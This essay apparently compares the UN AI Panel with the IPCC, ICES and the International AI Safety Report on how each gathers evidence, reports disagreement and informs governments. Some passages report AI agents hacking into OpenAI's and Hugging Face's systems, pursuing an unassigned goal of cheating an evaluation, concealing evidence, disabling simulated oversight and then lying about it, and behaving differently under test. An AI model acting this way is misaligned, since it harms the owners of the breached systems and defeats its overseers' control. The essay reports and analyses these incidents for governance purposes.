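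The EU panel can also gather evidence publicly. If at least three members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing with companies and other interested groups, and the Commission publishes who took part and what they concluded (Article 7). The UN AI Panel could do the same without any new powers. If a company declined a public invitation, governments would at least see that it had.

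The EU's powers may also not cover some of the most important evidence. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report the summer's incident, according to Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank. Incidents involving models already on sale may be treated differently. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about hacking incidents before announcing them, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). If Küsters is right, the Commission probably got its early warning about OpenAI more because the company cooperated than because the law required it.

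### Relying on developers' own tests

Tucker and colleagues noticed an inconsistency in the July report. The Panel warned that developers assess their own systems, yet its claims about AI's capabilities rely heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". Their examples were benchmark scores (results on standard tests) and the estimate of how fast task lengths are doubling. In their view, the Panel can't call self-assessment a structural weakness and then use the results without explaining how it corrects for the problem.

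The doubling estimate is the weaker example because it comes from METR, a non-profit that designs and runs its own tests. However, METR often needs the companies to give it access to their models.

The criticism of benchmarks is stronger. The Panel reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The research institute Epoch AI built that test with funding from OpenAI, which had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Meta owns 49% of Scale AI, one of the two organisations that created the test. The Panel's passage on the scores mentions neither tie, so a reader in a finance ministry wouldn't know to ask about them. The ties don't show that the scores are wrong, and models from several rival companies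 have improved on these tests.

The Panel doesn't seem to have answered this criticism directly. The closest it came was a week before the criticism, when Ressa told reporters that the Panel had been deliberately cautious and had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Requiring consensus keeps out a theory that only one member holds, but it doesn't help much with checking a number that all 40 members got from the same company.

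According to the United Nations, Amandeep Singh Gill, whose UN office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, said at the launch that the findings on unequal access to AI's benefits were "independently verified". "Independently reviewed" would have been more accurate, since the Panel ran no tests of its own.

Some evidence from developers deserves more trust. A company gains from publicising a high score but usually loses from admitting that its agents broke into someone else's computers, so the admission is more believable. There are exceptions, because an alarming result can also advertise how capable a model is. The Panel could state, next to each claim about capabilities, who produced the figure, who paid for the test, and whether anyone outside had reproduced it. That would take a few words per claim and answer most of the criticism.

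### How fisheries check what boats report

Fishing skippers also report their own catches, and a skipper who has gone over quota has a reason to report less. ICES therefore compares the reports with surveys by research ships. For mackerel, scientists count the eggs in the water every three years and work out how many adults spawned them. They also tow nets at set places each summer and release tagged fish to see how many turn up in the catch.

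If fish disappear from surveys faster than reported catches can explain, scientists have grounds to suspect unreported fishing. In the 2000s, ICES's model for North Sea cod used this gap to estimate how many fish had died beyond those boats had declared.

Misreporting does the most damage to the advice when it changes over time. Suppose boats take 200,000 tonnes of fish a year from a stock of 1 million tonnes, or 20%. If they have always reported half their catch, scientists will estimate the stock at 500,000 tonnes and still calculate the correct rate of 20%. They will advise a catch of 100,000 tonnes. The boats will report 100,000 tonnes while landing 200,000, so the errors will roughly cancel out.

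Suppose that the boats had always reported honestly and then started to hide half their catch. The surveys would still show about 1 million tonnes, but the recorded catch would fall to 100,000, so the fishing rate would appear to have dropped to 10%. Scientists might then advise a higher catch even though the boats were fishing the stock as heavily as before.

Developers' tests can mislead a panel. If a company has always tested its models leniently, its scores exaggerate how safe the models are but still show the trend. If it starts withholding bad results, the panel will see an improvement that didn't happen.

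Canada's experience with Newfoundland cod shows how badly industry data can mislead. In the 1980s government scientists estimated the stock partly from how much cod the trawlers caught per hour. The crews had good equipment and went where the remaining fish gathered, so their catch rates stayed high while the stock shrank. Research surveys pointed to a smaller stock, but the scientists gave too much weight to the trawlers' figures. In 1992 Canada closed the fishery, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs.

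Some boats also carry observers, who record what the crew catches and throws back. Studies of New England's groundfish fleet found that boats fished differently with an observer on board. In July, the UN AI Panel warned that AI models may similarly detect a test and behave differently. One remedy, which the Panel suggested, is to track how AI systems perform with real users after testing. But developers have no common standard for sharing such data without exposing users' private conversations, and they can't see how people use models that anyone can download.

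False catch reports can also lead to penalties. In the early 2000s, Scottish skippers landed undeclared mackerel and herring worth about £63 million. Courts later fined them, and the EU cut Britain's and Ireland's mackerel quotas for years to make up for the overfishing. An AI company that gave the UN AI Panel a misleading test result would face no penalty from the UN.

The comparison with fisheries doesn't apply to models that companies haven't released. A research ship doesn't need a fishing company's permission to lower a net, and outsiders can similarly test a released model through the interface that customers use. But they can examine an unreleased model only if the company agrees or a regulator has the power to require access.

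### How often panels report

The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete an assessment and considers only papers that journals have accepted by a cut-off date. For the physical science report of August 2021, that date was the end of January. IPBES, the biodiversity platform that assesses research on nature for governments, takes about three years. Both spend part of that time on government approval.

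The IPCC and IPBES also have faster routes. The IPCC published its special report on 1.5°C of warming less than three years after governments asked for one. At the end of July 2020, IPBES brought 22 experts together online to discuss how damage to nature contributes to pandemics, and published their report three months later. It could move that fast because governments didn't have to approve the text.

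| Body | Main report | Faster route |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Every six to seven years | Special reports, in two to three years |
| IPBES | About three years per assessment | Workshop reports, in a few months |
| International AI Safety Report | Yearly | Key Updates |
| UN AI Panel | Yearly | Thematic briefs |

A long reporting cycle suits climate science better than AI, because the main findings about warming change little between reports. Even a year is too long for AI, so Bengio's team supplemented the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) with Key Updates, which are short reports on what has changed. The team published one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on technical safeguards in November, ahead of the next full report.

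More frequent reports strain the people who write them. The unpaid members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held a three-day meeting and more than 60 online meetings to finish the July report on time, and the next is due by May 2027. Rushed reports also reach some readers later than others. The panel offers the July report's summary in all six UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. Ministries that work in Arabic or Chinese therefore benefit less from the promise that every government gets the findings at the same time.

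The short reports also give the Panel more control over which subjects get attention. In July it listed AI and the environment, child safety, and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects for briefs. The first brief was instead about AI agents escaping human control, the danger that Bengio's non-profit works on. Tucker and colleagues had already complained that the July report's priorities matched the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. The summer's events are a good enough reason for the choice, since governments urgently wanted to understand them. But the Panel would be easier to defend if it published its criteria for choosing subjects.

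### The first thematic brief as a test

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, without a person directing the individual steps. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, is dated 21 July. The UN AI Panel published its brief two months later, on 21 September, as government leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly.

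The Panel had even less time with the best evidence. OpenAI released a 38-page technical report on 26 August, having worked with the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). The brief came out 26 days later. The EU's panel has a legal route to company information, which the Panel lacks, but it held a special meeting on incidents of this kind after the brief was published, on 9 October, according to the European Commission.

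The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. These are better sources than the Panel usually has. Hugging Face had its own records of the break-in and little reason to make OpenAI look good, so its account could be used to check OpenAI's. Records of sales in Japan similarly exposed false catch reports for southern bluefin tuna. METR could judge the evidence for itself, though it presumably relied on OpenAI for access to the internal records. The Panel had this material only because the companies had disclosed so much.

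The Panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version", the UN's label for a text released before editing is finished. The label doesn't show how thoroughly outside scientists had reviewed the content. The Panel promised to post updated versions at the same web address and to list the earlier ones, so readers will be able to see what has changed. This is a sensible way to publish early, but a minister who read the brief in September is unlikely to check for corrections later.

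In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI separated what the incident showed from what might happen later. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. Both choices were right, because a single incident shows that something can happen but gives almost no information about how often it will.

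Separating what the agents did from why they did it is harder. The brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, describes the agents as having "collectively pursued a goal that developers had not assigned", which was to cheat on an evaluation. Investigators can observe the agents' actions and read their messages, but they have to infer a goal. The inference is reasonable here because many of the actions, including efforts to hide the evidence, served the same end. The further claim that current training methods can produce such goals rests largely on other research. If a brief had separate sections on what happened, the likely causes and what might happen in the future, readers could accept the first without accepting the rest.

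The press release was less careful than that. It offered two explanations for the incident. The more ordinary was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and the more worrying was that training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The Panel's conclusion that safeguarding was "unravelling", a word that news reports repeated, is a claim about the whole field. Anthropic's admission in late July that its models had hacked into three companies during tests gives the claim some support, but two developers' disclosures can't show how common such failures are or how many safeguards held.

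The Panel acknowledged in the brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. A body that receives reports from many companies could do so, but the Panel has no right to receive such reports. Its next brief on such an incident will again depend on a company deciding to disclose one.

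## Stating conclusions when the experts disagree

Experts who read the same evidence can still disagree about what it means, and a panel has to turn their views into one text. Suppose that 30 of a panel's 40 experts put the chance of some disaster at 0.1% and the other ten put it at 20%. The panel could truthfully report that every member puts the chance at 0.1% or more, that most members think the disaster very unlikely, or that the average estimate is about 5%. A minister would probably act only on the last of these statements.

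### Four ways to write one text

| Method | A panel that uses it | What readers learn about disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus wording | UN AI Panel | Little, because the text keeps mostly what nearly everyone accepts |
| Majority view with recorded dissent | International Agency for Research on Cancer | What the minority thought and why |
| A chair decides after consulting others | International AI Safety Report | What the chair and writers choose to report, plus any dissent that advisers add |
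| Ranges with stated confidence | IPCC | How far apart the plausible answers are and how good the evidence is |

With consensus wording, members revise a sentence until all or nearly all of them can accept it. The finding is then hard to dismiss as one faction's opinion, but claims that only some members believe tend to disappear. If everyone must agree, one member can also block a sentence, which is why the UN AI Panel decided that no member could veto the majority's view.

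A panel can publish the minority's reasons alongside its conclusion. In May 2011, about 30 scientists met at the International Agency for Research on Cancer to assess the radio waves that mobile phones emit. Most saw limited evidence that heavy use causes brain tumours, and the agency classified the waves as "possibly carcinogenic". A few thought the evidence inadequate even for that. The published summary gave their reasons, including that the main studies were inconsistent and that brain tumours had not become more common as phones spread. Outsiders could check those reasons against later cancer statistics. But publishing dissent lets a company or government that dislikes a finding quote the minority as if it were half the panel.

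A chair with the final say can settle disputes quickly and keep a text coherent, but readers have to trust the chair's judgement. A range lets a panel avoid choosing between estimates. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C. Scientists whose best estimates are 2.7°C and 3.8°C can both sign that statement because they are estimating the same quantity. Experts who disagree about whether AI systems could escape human control often have no common quantity for a range to describe.

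### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC's 2010 guidance asks authors to judge a finding in two ways. One is confidence, which expresses how far readers can trust the finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement among sources and experts as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. There is no formula for combining them, but more evidence and more agreement should both raise confidence.

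**Likelihood** expresses the probability that something has happened or will happen.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors are supposed to state a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high.

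In an invented example, twelve research groups, none at an AI company, test whether AI agents ignore an instruction to stop in at least 1% of long tasks. They use different methods, and eleven find a rate above 1%. The evidence is robust and the agreement is high, so the panel has high confidence in the claim. If a statistical analysis of all twelve results gives a 93% chance that the true rate is above 1%, the panel can write that agents "very likely" ignore the instruction that often.

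Suppose that all twelve results came from two developers running the same test. Agreement would still be high, but the evidence would be limited, because one flaw in the test could have produced all the results. The panel might have medium confidence at best. It should drop "very likely" and report only what the developers found.

A claim that AI agents will cause a disaster by 2035 would get a low confidence rating and no likelihood estimate, since few studies address it and experts disagree. Low confidence means the panel can't tell whether a disaster will happen, not that one is unlikely. Many readers will miss the difference. The IPCC's guidance therefore reserves low-confidence findings for matters of major concern and asks authors to explain why they include them.

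The scales have known weaknesses. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that people read the likelihood terms as less extreme than the IPCC intends, taking "very likely" to mean a chance well below 90%. Printing the numbers next to the words helped. The InterAcademy Council's 2010 review found that authors had also attached high confidence to statements too vague to refute. A panel could, for example, express very high confidence that AI will affect many jobs without giving a labour minister any useful information.

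### How the International AI Safety Report settles disputes

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. Bengio chose the writers and had the final decision on the content, including the wording. Every country that attended the Bletchley Park summit could nominate one member of an advisory panel, as could the UN. Bengio and his secretariat had to seek agreement among these nominees, and he decided if they failed. The nominees then saw a near-final draft, and anyone who still disagreed could have a dissent printed as a footnote or in an appendix.

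A government's nominee could therefore add words to the report but couldn't delete any. In the IPCC's approval sessions, by contrast, a delegate can hold up a sentence until it is removed.

Only one nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, had dissents printed in the interim report of May 2024. He thought the report's tone was too negative and might leave policymakers feeling the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later editions to cover AI's effects on education and democracy, and the use of human rights assessments, whose absence he called a significant omission.

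Seoighe's complaint about tone was a useful warning, but it didn't identify a finding he thought was wrong, so readers had nothing to check. Contrary to his request about scope, the 2026 edition covers less than the full 2025 report, because it concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and leaves broader concerns, including human rights, to bodies such as the UN AI Panel.

In that edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the division of power a little differently. The writing team, led by the chair, "jointly had full discretion" over the content, while the chair has ultimate responsibility and the advisory panel gave only technical feedback. These statements are compatible as long as Bengio and his writers agree, but outsiders can't tell whose view would prevail if they didn't. A disclaimer adds that the report doesn't necessarily represent the chair's own views. If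 that means he let the writers report opinions he rejects, it is to his credit.

The contents page of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* has no section for differing views. Perhaps no nominee had any, or perhaps the rule on dissent had lapsed, since the British document covered only the first report. But the report's official summary, which the British government updated in July 2025, still said that the report could note dissenting views. One sentence on whether anyone had asked for a dissent would have cleared this up.

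The 29 countries that nominated advisers for 2026 include China but not the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based. A right to print a dissent does not help a government that has no nominee.

### How the 2026 edition reports disagreement

The 2026 edition describes disagreements among experts in general instead of printing dissents from its advisers. On loss of control, it reports that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. This helps readers watch for evidence on each point.

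But "some" and "others" could describe an even split or one in which 95% of experts are on the same side. The edition says that opinion "varies greatly" but not how many experts hold each view.

The edition uses four scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It calls all four plausible and gives no probabilities. Scenarios let experts write a joint text without agreeing on a forecast, but they also give weak possibilities the same space as strong ones. Five months later, at the launch of the UN AI Panel's report, Bengio said that some researchers believed AI had reached a plateau and added, "There is no evidence for that", according to the United Nations transcript. He also said that companies' progress could still stall at any time. A minister who had read only the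 four scenarios wouldn't have known how little evidence there was for the first.

The edition is more precise where it uses forecasts. In a pilot study, people estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. Bengio and colleagues reported the groups separately, so readers can see that specialists considered such rapid progress more likely, which a single average would have hidden. The forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

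### The dispute over the UN AI Panel's July report

The UN AI Panel's mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. Its July report states that it reflects a broad consensus and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably they meant "unanimous").

Tucker and colleagues complained that the result was a "smoothed broad consensus". They want the Panel to publish the threshold at which it declares a consensus and explain how it handles minority positions. They expect 40 experts from many disciplines to disagree, and they want the report to set out the competing views and the basis for each, using calibrated language about confidence.

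They weakened their case slightly by misquoting the report as saying that "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members disagreed with something. The actual sentence only allows members to disagree.

The Panel admitted a good deal of uncertainty in a section on evidence gaps, which lists seven areas where it couldn't draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the economy, and the use of AI to make biological weapons. However, a gap in the evidence is different from a disagreement about it. The Panel says economic forecasts diverge because they assume different things about how fast firms will adopt AI and how much new work it will create. Among the report's references, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to raise productivity by no more than 0.71% over ten years, while Goldman Sachs has estimated that it could raise global output by 7%. The two figures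 measure different things, but not different enough to explain a tenfold gap. Bengio told reporters that economists typically disagree because they picture different futures for AI itself. A finance ministry could use that explanation to decide what to ask before trusting either number.

The report's most serious warning is that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" could mean a chance of one in a thousand or one in two. Under the IPCC's rules, the authors would have had to rate the evidence and agreement behind this claim. They would probably have given it low or medium confidence and no likelihood rating, which sounds weaker but tells readers more.

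At the launch Ressa said that the most contested findings needed "the most evidence and the most negotiation", and she again called the report the minimum that all the members agreed on. But the report's summary describes the analysis as "balanced", without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism. The minimum level of concern that 40 people can agree on is not a balanced estimate of a danger, though a government that read the report without hearing Ressa would probably take it for one.

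The argument for cautious wording is that more governments will accept it. If even the most sceptical members sign a warning, a government that wants to ignore it can't easily find a member to quote in its defence. Ressa made a similar argument when she called the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila", but she credited its lack of policy recommendations rather than its mild wording. There's little evidence that mild wording wins anyone over, and the United States voted against the Panel's membership before the Panel had written anything. It would be better to keep the agreed minimum, label it as such, and print next to it what a substantial minority of members believe.

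### Members on "apocalyptic" language

Public argument about AI had become much louder by September 2026. The Straits Times reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said AI developers believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". An engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July said it might already be too late to prevent this. On 21 September, the day the UN AI Panel published its brief on AI agents, a reporter asked panel members about such statements.

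Barral's reply that investing in fear was not helpful got much of the attention. Ressa objected that people had long described AI as either the end of everything or nothing much, when the truth was "far more nuanced". Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said experts still disagree about the extrapolation.

None of the three said that the danger was small, and Bengio wanted the discussion to include how severe the risks are. They mainly objected to the tone, though someone reading a headline about experts warning against apocalyptic rhetoric could easily think they objected to the worry itself. Bengio's distinction is worth writing into a panel's reports. But if a panel publishes only what its members know, it leaves the extrapolation to people like Coxon, who will do it without 39 colleagues checking the argument.

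### Do panels understate dangers?

In a 2013 article subtitled "Erring on the side of least drama?", Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues compared past climate projections with what later happened. They concluded that scientists, and especially the IPCC's reports on physical science, had underestimated at least some important effects of warming. For example, satellites showed sea level rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate in 2001 had been about 2. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than most models had projected.

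They attributed this to scientists' professional values, which include restraint and scepticism. Scientists also expect to lose more credibility from a false alarm than from a missed danger, so they demand stronger evidence for dramatic claims than for less dramatic ones. This is close to what Ressa said about contested findings.

The IPCC's 2007 report shows how a panel can unintentionally leave the most dangerous part of a problem out of its headline range because it is the part the panel understands least. Glaciologists could not agree on how much faster the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica might slide into the sea, so the summary's projected sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s left out any future speeding-up of the ice. The text disclosed this omission, but many readers remembered only the 59 centimetres.

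Other evidence suggests that climate scientists do not always understate their findings. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued to grow. The actual rate has been closer to 0.2°C, partly because countries cut ozone-destroying chemicals, which also warm the planet. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 14 were consistent with observed warming, after allowing for actual emissions and other influences on the climate. The climate scientists Judith Curry and Peter Webster argued in 2013 that seeking consensus can make experts overconfident, which is a different fault from understatement. The claim about Himalayan glaciers was an exaggeration that got through review.

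The record therefore suggests that panels are too cautious on some kinds of questions, but not on all. The IPCC did well on average temperature, which scientists understood well and could measure everywhere. It was too cautious about ice, where the experts were divided and the processes could become self-reinforcing. Most questions about advanced AI look more like the questions about ice than those about temperature.

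Experts have already underestimated AI progress in one case. Bengio and colleagues cite forecasters who gave AI an even chance of answering 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in the FrontierMath test by 2030. The UN AI Panel reported a top score of 88% on that test in 2026. The two figures may not cover the same problems, and they measure an ability, not a danger. But an assessment based on the median forecast would have been about four years off on when AI would reach this level.

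### Why rare catastrophes are the hardest case

Engineers can estimate the risk of some disasters that have never happened. In 1975 the American nuclear regulator's Reactor Safety Study broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated how often each would occur, and combined the results. If a pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails one time in 100 when needed, both will fail about once in 10,000 years, provided that no single cause disables them together. Experts who disagree about the overall risk can then debate specific estimates, such as how often the pump fails.

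Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this method doesn't transfer easily to AI because it assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system can fail. General-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, can fail in ways that hide the error, and reaches its decisions by a process nobody can fully inspect. Experts therefore disagree about which chains of events are possible and how probable each link is. Most analyses of catastrophic AI risk deal with this by presenting stories or sets of scenarios, with few ways to compare how likely they are.

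Numbers can mislead too. In January 1979 the regulator withdrew its support for the Reactor Safety Study's summary, after reviewers found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The study had still been useful. Its list of what could go wrong was more reliable than its probabilities, and it had drawn attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, both of which played a part in the accident.

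Consensus wording is poorly suited to this kind of risk. Data from past catastrophes can't settle the argument, so claims about the risk stay contested, and a consensus process waters down or removes contested claims. Averaging the members' estimates can instead give one member too much influence. If 39 members put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and one puts it at 90%, the average is above 2%, more than twenty times what the other 39 estimated. Publishing all 40 estimates anonymously, with the main reasons for the high and low ones, would avoid both problems. It would also attract headlines about the highest figure, and members might object that their numbers were little more than guesses. These are real drawbacks, but without the panel's estimates the public gets its numbers from whoever is most willing to publicize one.

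The IPCC's likelihood terms don't help much here either, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from zero to 1%. For a disaster that would kill a million people, that range includes both a 0.5% chance, which means 5,000 expected deaths, and a 0.0005% chance, which means five.

In 2021 the IPCC found a better way to present uncertainty about the ice sheets. It gave a likely sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions stayed very high. It added, with low confidence, that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists don't understand some ice processes well. Engineers planning a sea wall could use the likely range for an ordinary town and the higher figure for a nuclear plant.

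A panel on AI could copy this, but it would need a test for what to include, because experts can rule out very little about the next 20 years. The IPCC could justify its 2-metre figure because published studies described specific ways the ice might collapse, and some AI dangers would pass the same test. Bengio and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it, so a panel could describe how a more capable system might escape control and say, with low confidence, that it can't exclude this. A prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2030 would need much more evidence, because no experiment has come close to supporting that date or that outcome.

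## Linking findings to decisions that governments remain free to make

A panel can word its findings carefully and still change nothing if no government has to deal with them. Sundqvist and Linke compared ICES and the IPCC on this point. ICES gives its catch advice in tonnes to ministers who have to set a catch limit in tonnes before the next fishing year. The IPCC gives long reports to the countries in the UN climate treaty, which can use whatever suits them without explaining why they left out the rest. The treaty has a committee that passes scientific information to negotiators, but nobody has to use it.

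Climate summits show how much freedom non-binding scientific advice leaves governments. In 2015 governments asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C of warming. When it came out in 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let that year's summit "welcome" it, so the summit welcomed its "timely completion" instead. In November 2026 the UK Department for Energy Security & Net Zero complained in *UK Government position on COP31 Outcome* that the main decision proposed at COP31 in Antalya "moves us backwards on the science".

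ICES's advice is closely linked to decisions because it gives a specific number to a body that must set one, but Sundqvist and Linke concede that it has often failed to protect North Atlantic fish stocks. They add that ministers who override the advice for social and economic reasons aren't necessarily failing, since this can be "democracy in action".

The comparison between climate and fisheries explains why governments consider scientific advice better than it explains why they follow it. Ministers can't avoid ICES's advice, but linking it to their decisions doesn't change their reasons for setting quotas above it. Climate and fisheries also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of that link. A fish stock usually involves a handful of governments, and cutting a quota costs far less than giving up coal and oil.

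The IPCC's findings can also lead to a decision quickly when a country already has a process for using them. The 2018 report found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting global carbon dioxide emissions to net zero around 2050. In May 2019 the UK's official climate advisers used this finding to recommend a national target of net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, and Parliament made it law the next month. This process came from British law rather than the climate treaty. The law had already created a committee to recommend a target based on climate science and required the government to set one.

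### A guaranteed hearing: Geneva, July 2026

The weakest kind of link only ensures that governments hear the findings, as the UN AI Panel's yearly presentation at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance does. Under the UN General Assembly's resolution, the Dialogue's two co-chairs then write a summary of the meeting.

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The Panel had an hour on the first morning, before the government speeches, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Panel's report had been public for only five days, so most ministers had presumably cleared their speeches before their officials could study it.

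*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States took part at working level, through a White House adviser who emphasised AI adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a legal analysis of the governments' statements, found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights, while the main bloc of developing countries, Türkiye and Japan left them out. The statements offered very little on which forum should deal with AI as a risk to peace or security. Access to the technology was the recurring theme.

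The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI's promise for development, if countries weigh it against the risks
- the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills
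- human rights, and especially the protection of children
- the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to meet

None of the four repeats the Panel's central warning, that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. Governments did take up its finding that the divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to shape AI as well as unequal access, and the co-chairs' summary calls for building "capacity, not access alone". Developing countries had been asking for this long before the Panel existed, so the report probably confirmed their position more than it changed it.

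The preparations had shown the same pattern. In six months of consultations, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most of the others put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Capacity is a reasonable priority for a country with few data centres and few specialists. But this difference in priorities meant that a panel warning about the most capable systems was speaking mainly to governments that had come to discuss building capacity.

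Opinions of the meeting varied. Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, argues that the United States and China attended but were reluctant to make collective commitments. He quotes Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights organisation WITNESS, who was glad to see her group's concerns in the Panel's report but said that "naming harms is not the same as governing them". Participants at a Brookings Institution discussion later in July were more positive, and some thought the report had extended the UN's discussion of AI from capacity-building to safety and security.

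The next Dialogue is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, and its co-chairs took up the role in October, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Panel's next report is due at about the same time. If it again comes out only a few days before the Dialogue, governments will have negotiated most of their "common understandings" without it. The Panel could avoid this by releasing its main findings early in the year. It may have no later Dialogue at which to present its work, because the Assembly has scheduled only one more, while the Panel's members serve until 2029.

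### Comply or explain: the UK's climate advisers

A government that must give reasons for rejecting advice can't ignore it. The UK's Climate Change Committee, a small group of independent experts, recommends "carbon budgets", which cap the country's greenhouse gas emissions over five years. Under section 9 of the *Climate Change Act 2008*, the minister must take the recommendation into account. The minister may set a different level, but must then publish the reasons.

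Ministers had to set the latest carbon budget, the seventh, which covers 2038 to 2042, by 30 June 2026, according to Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*. They proposed the level the committee had recommended, a cut of about 87% from 1990 levels. They had also accepted its recommended level for each earlier budget, so no minister has yet had to explain in writing why they chose a different one.

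This record may show that the duty works, because a minister who departs from the committee's number has to defend a different one in public. It may also show that distant targets are easy to accept, since a minister who agrees in 2026 to a limit for 2038 will almost certainly be out of office when it applies. Both are probably true, but the second fits how the government treats measures whose burdens come sooner. In the House of Lords debate on the budget, Lord Moynihan, a critic, cited the committee's estimate that households would have to eat 25% less meat and dairy. The minister said that the government had no intention of telling people how to live and that accepting the committee's target "does not mean we replicate its pathway" (Hansard, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026).

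The committee also reports on progress every year, and the minister must lay a response to its points before Parliament by 15 October, under the part of the Act headed *The Committee on Climate Change*. The government can extend that deadline itself, and *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2023) moved it to 31 October for that year.

This duty sets no standard for the quality of the response. The Committee on Climate Change's *Committee comments on Government response to CCC's 2019 Progress Report* (2019) quotes its chief executive, Chris Stark, as saying that the government had "a plan for a plan". Seven years later the committee again found that the government was moving too slowly, according to the Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026). In November 2026 the MPs on the ESNZ Committee, which scrutinises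 energy policy, criticised ministers for failing to act on its recommendations, especially about preparing the country for a hotter climate.

MPs can question a minister about even a poor response, and campaigners can compare it with the previous year's. The same Act also gives the courts a role. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net zero strategy was unlawful, partly because it didn't explain to Parliament in enough detail how the policies would meet the carbon budgets.

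The arrangement depends on a law that Parliament can repeal. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal it, although Conservative governments had accepted several of the budgets. The Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Zero sum game* (2026) concludes that the political consensus behind British climate policy has broken down.

An international panel has no parliament that can summon a government, but the General Assembly could ask each member state to publish a short reply to the UN AI Panel's report, stating which findings it disputes and what it is doing about the others. Because the Panel makes no recommendations, governments would respond to its findings rather than accept or reject a policy. Many replies would be vague, as British ones have been, but readers could compare a country's 2028 reply with its 2027 one.

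### A formal alert to a regulator

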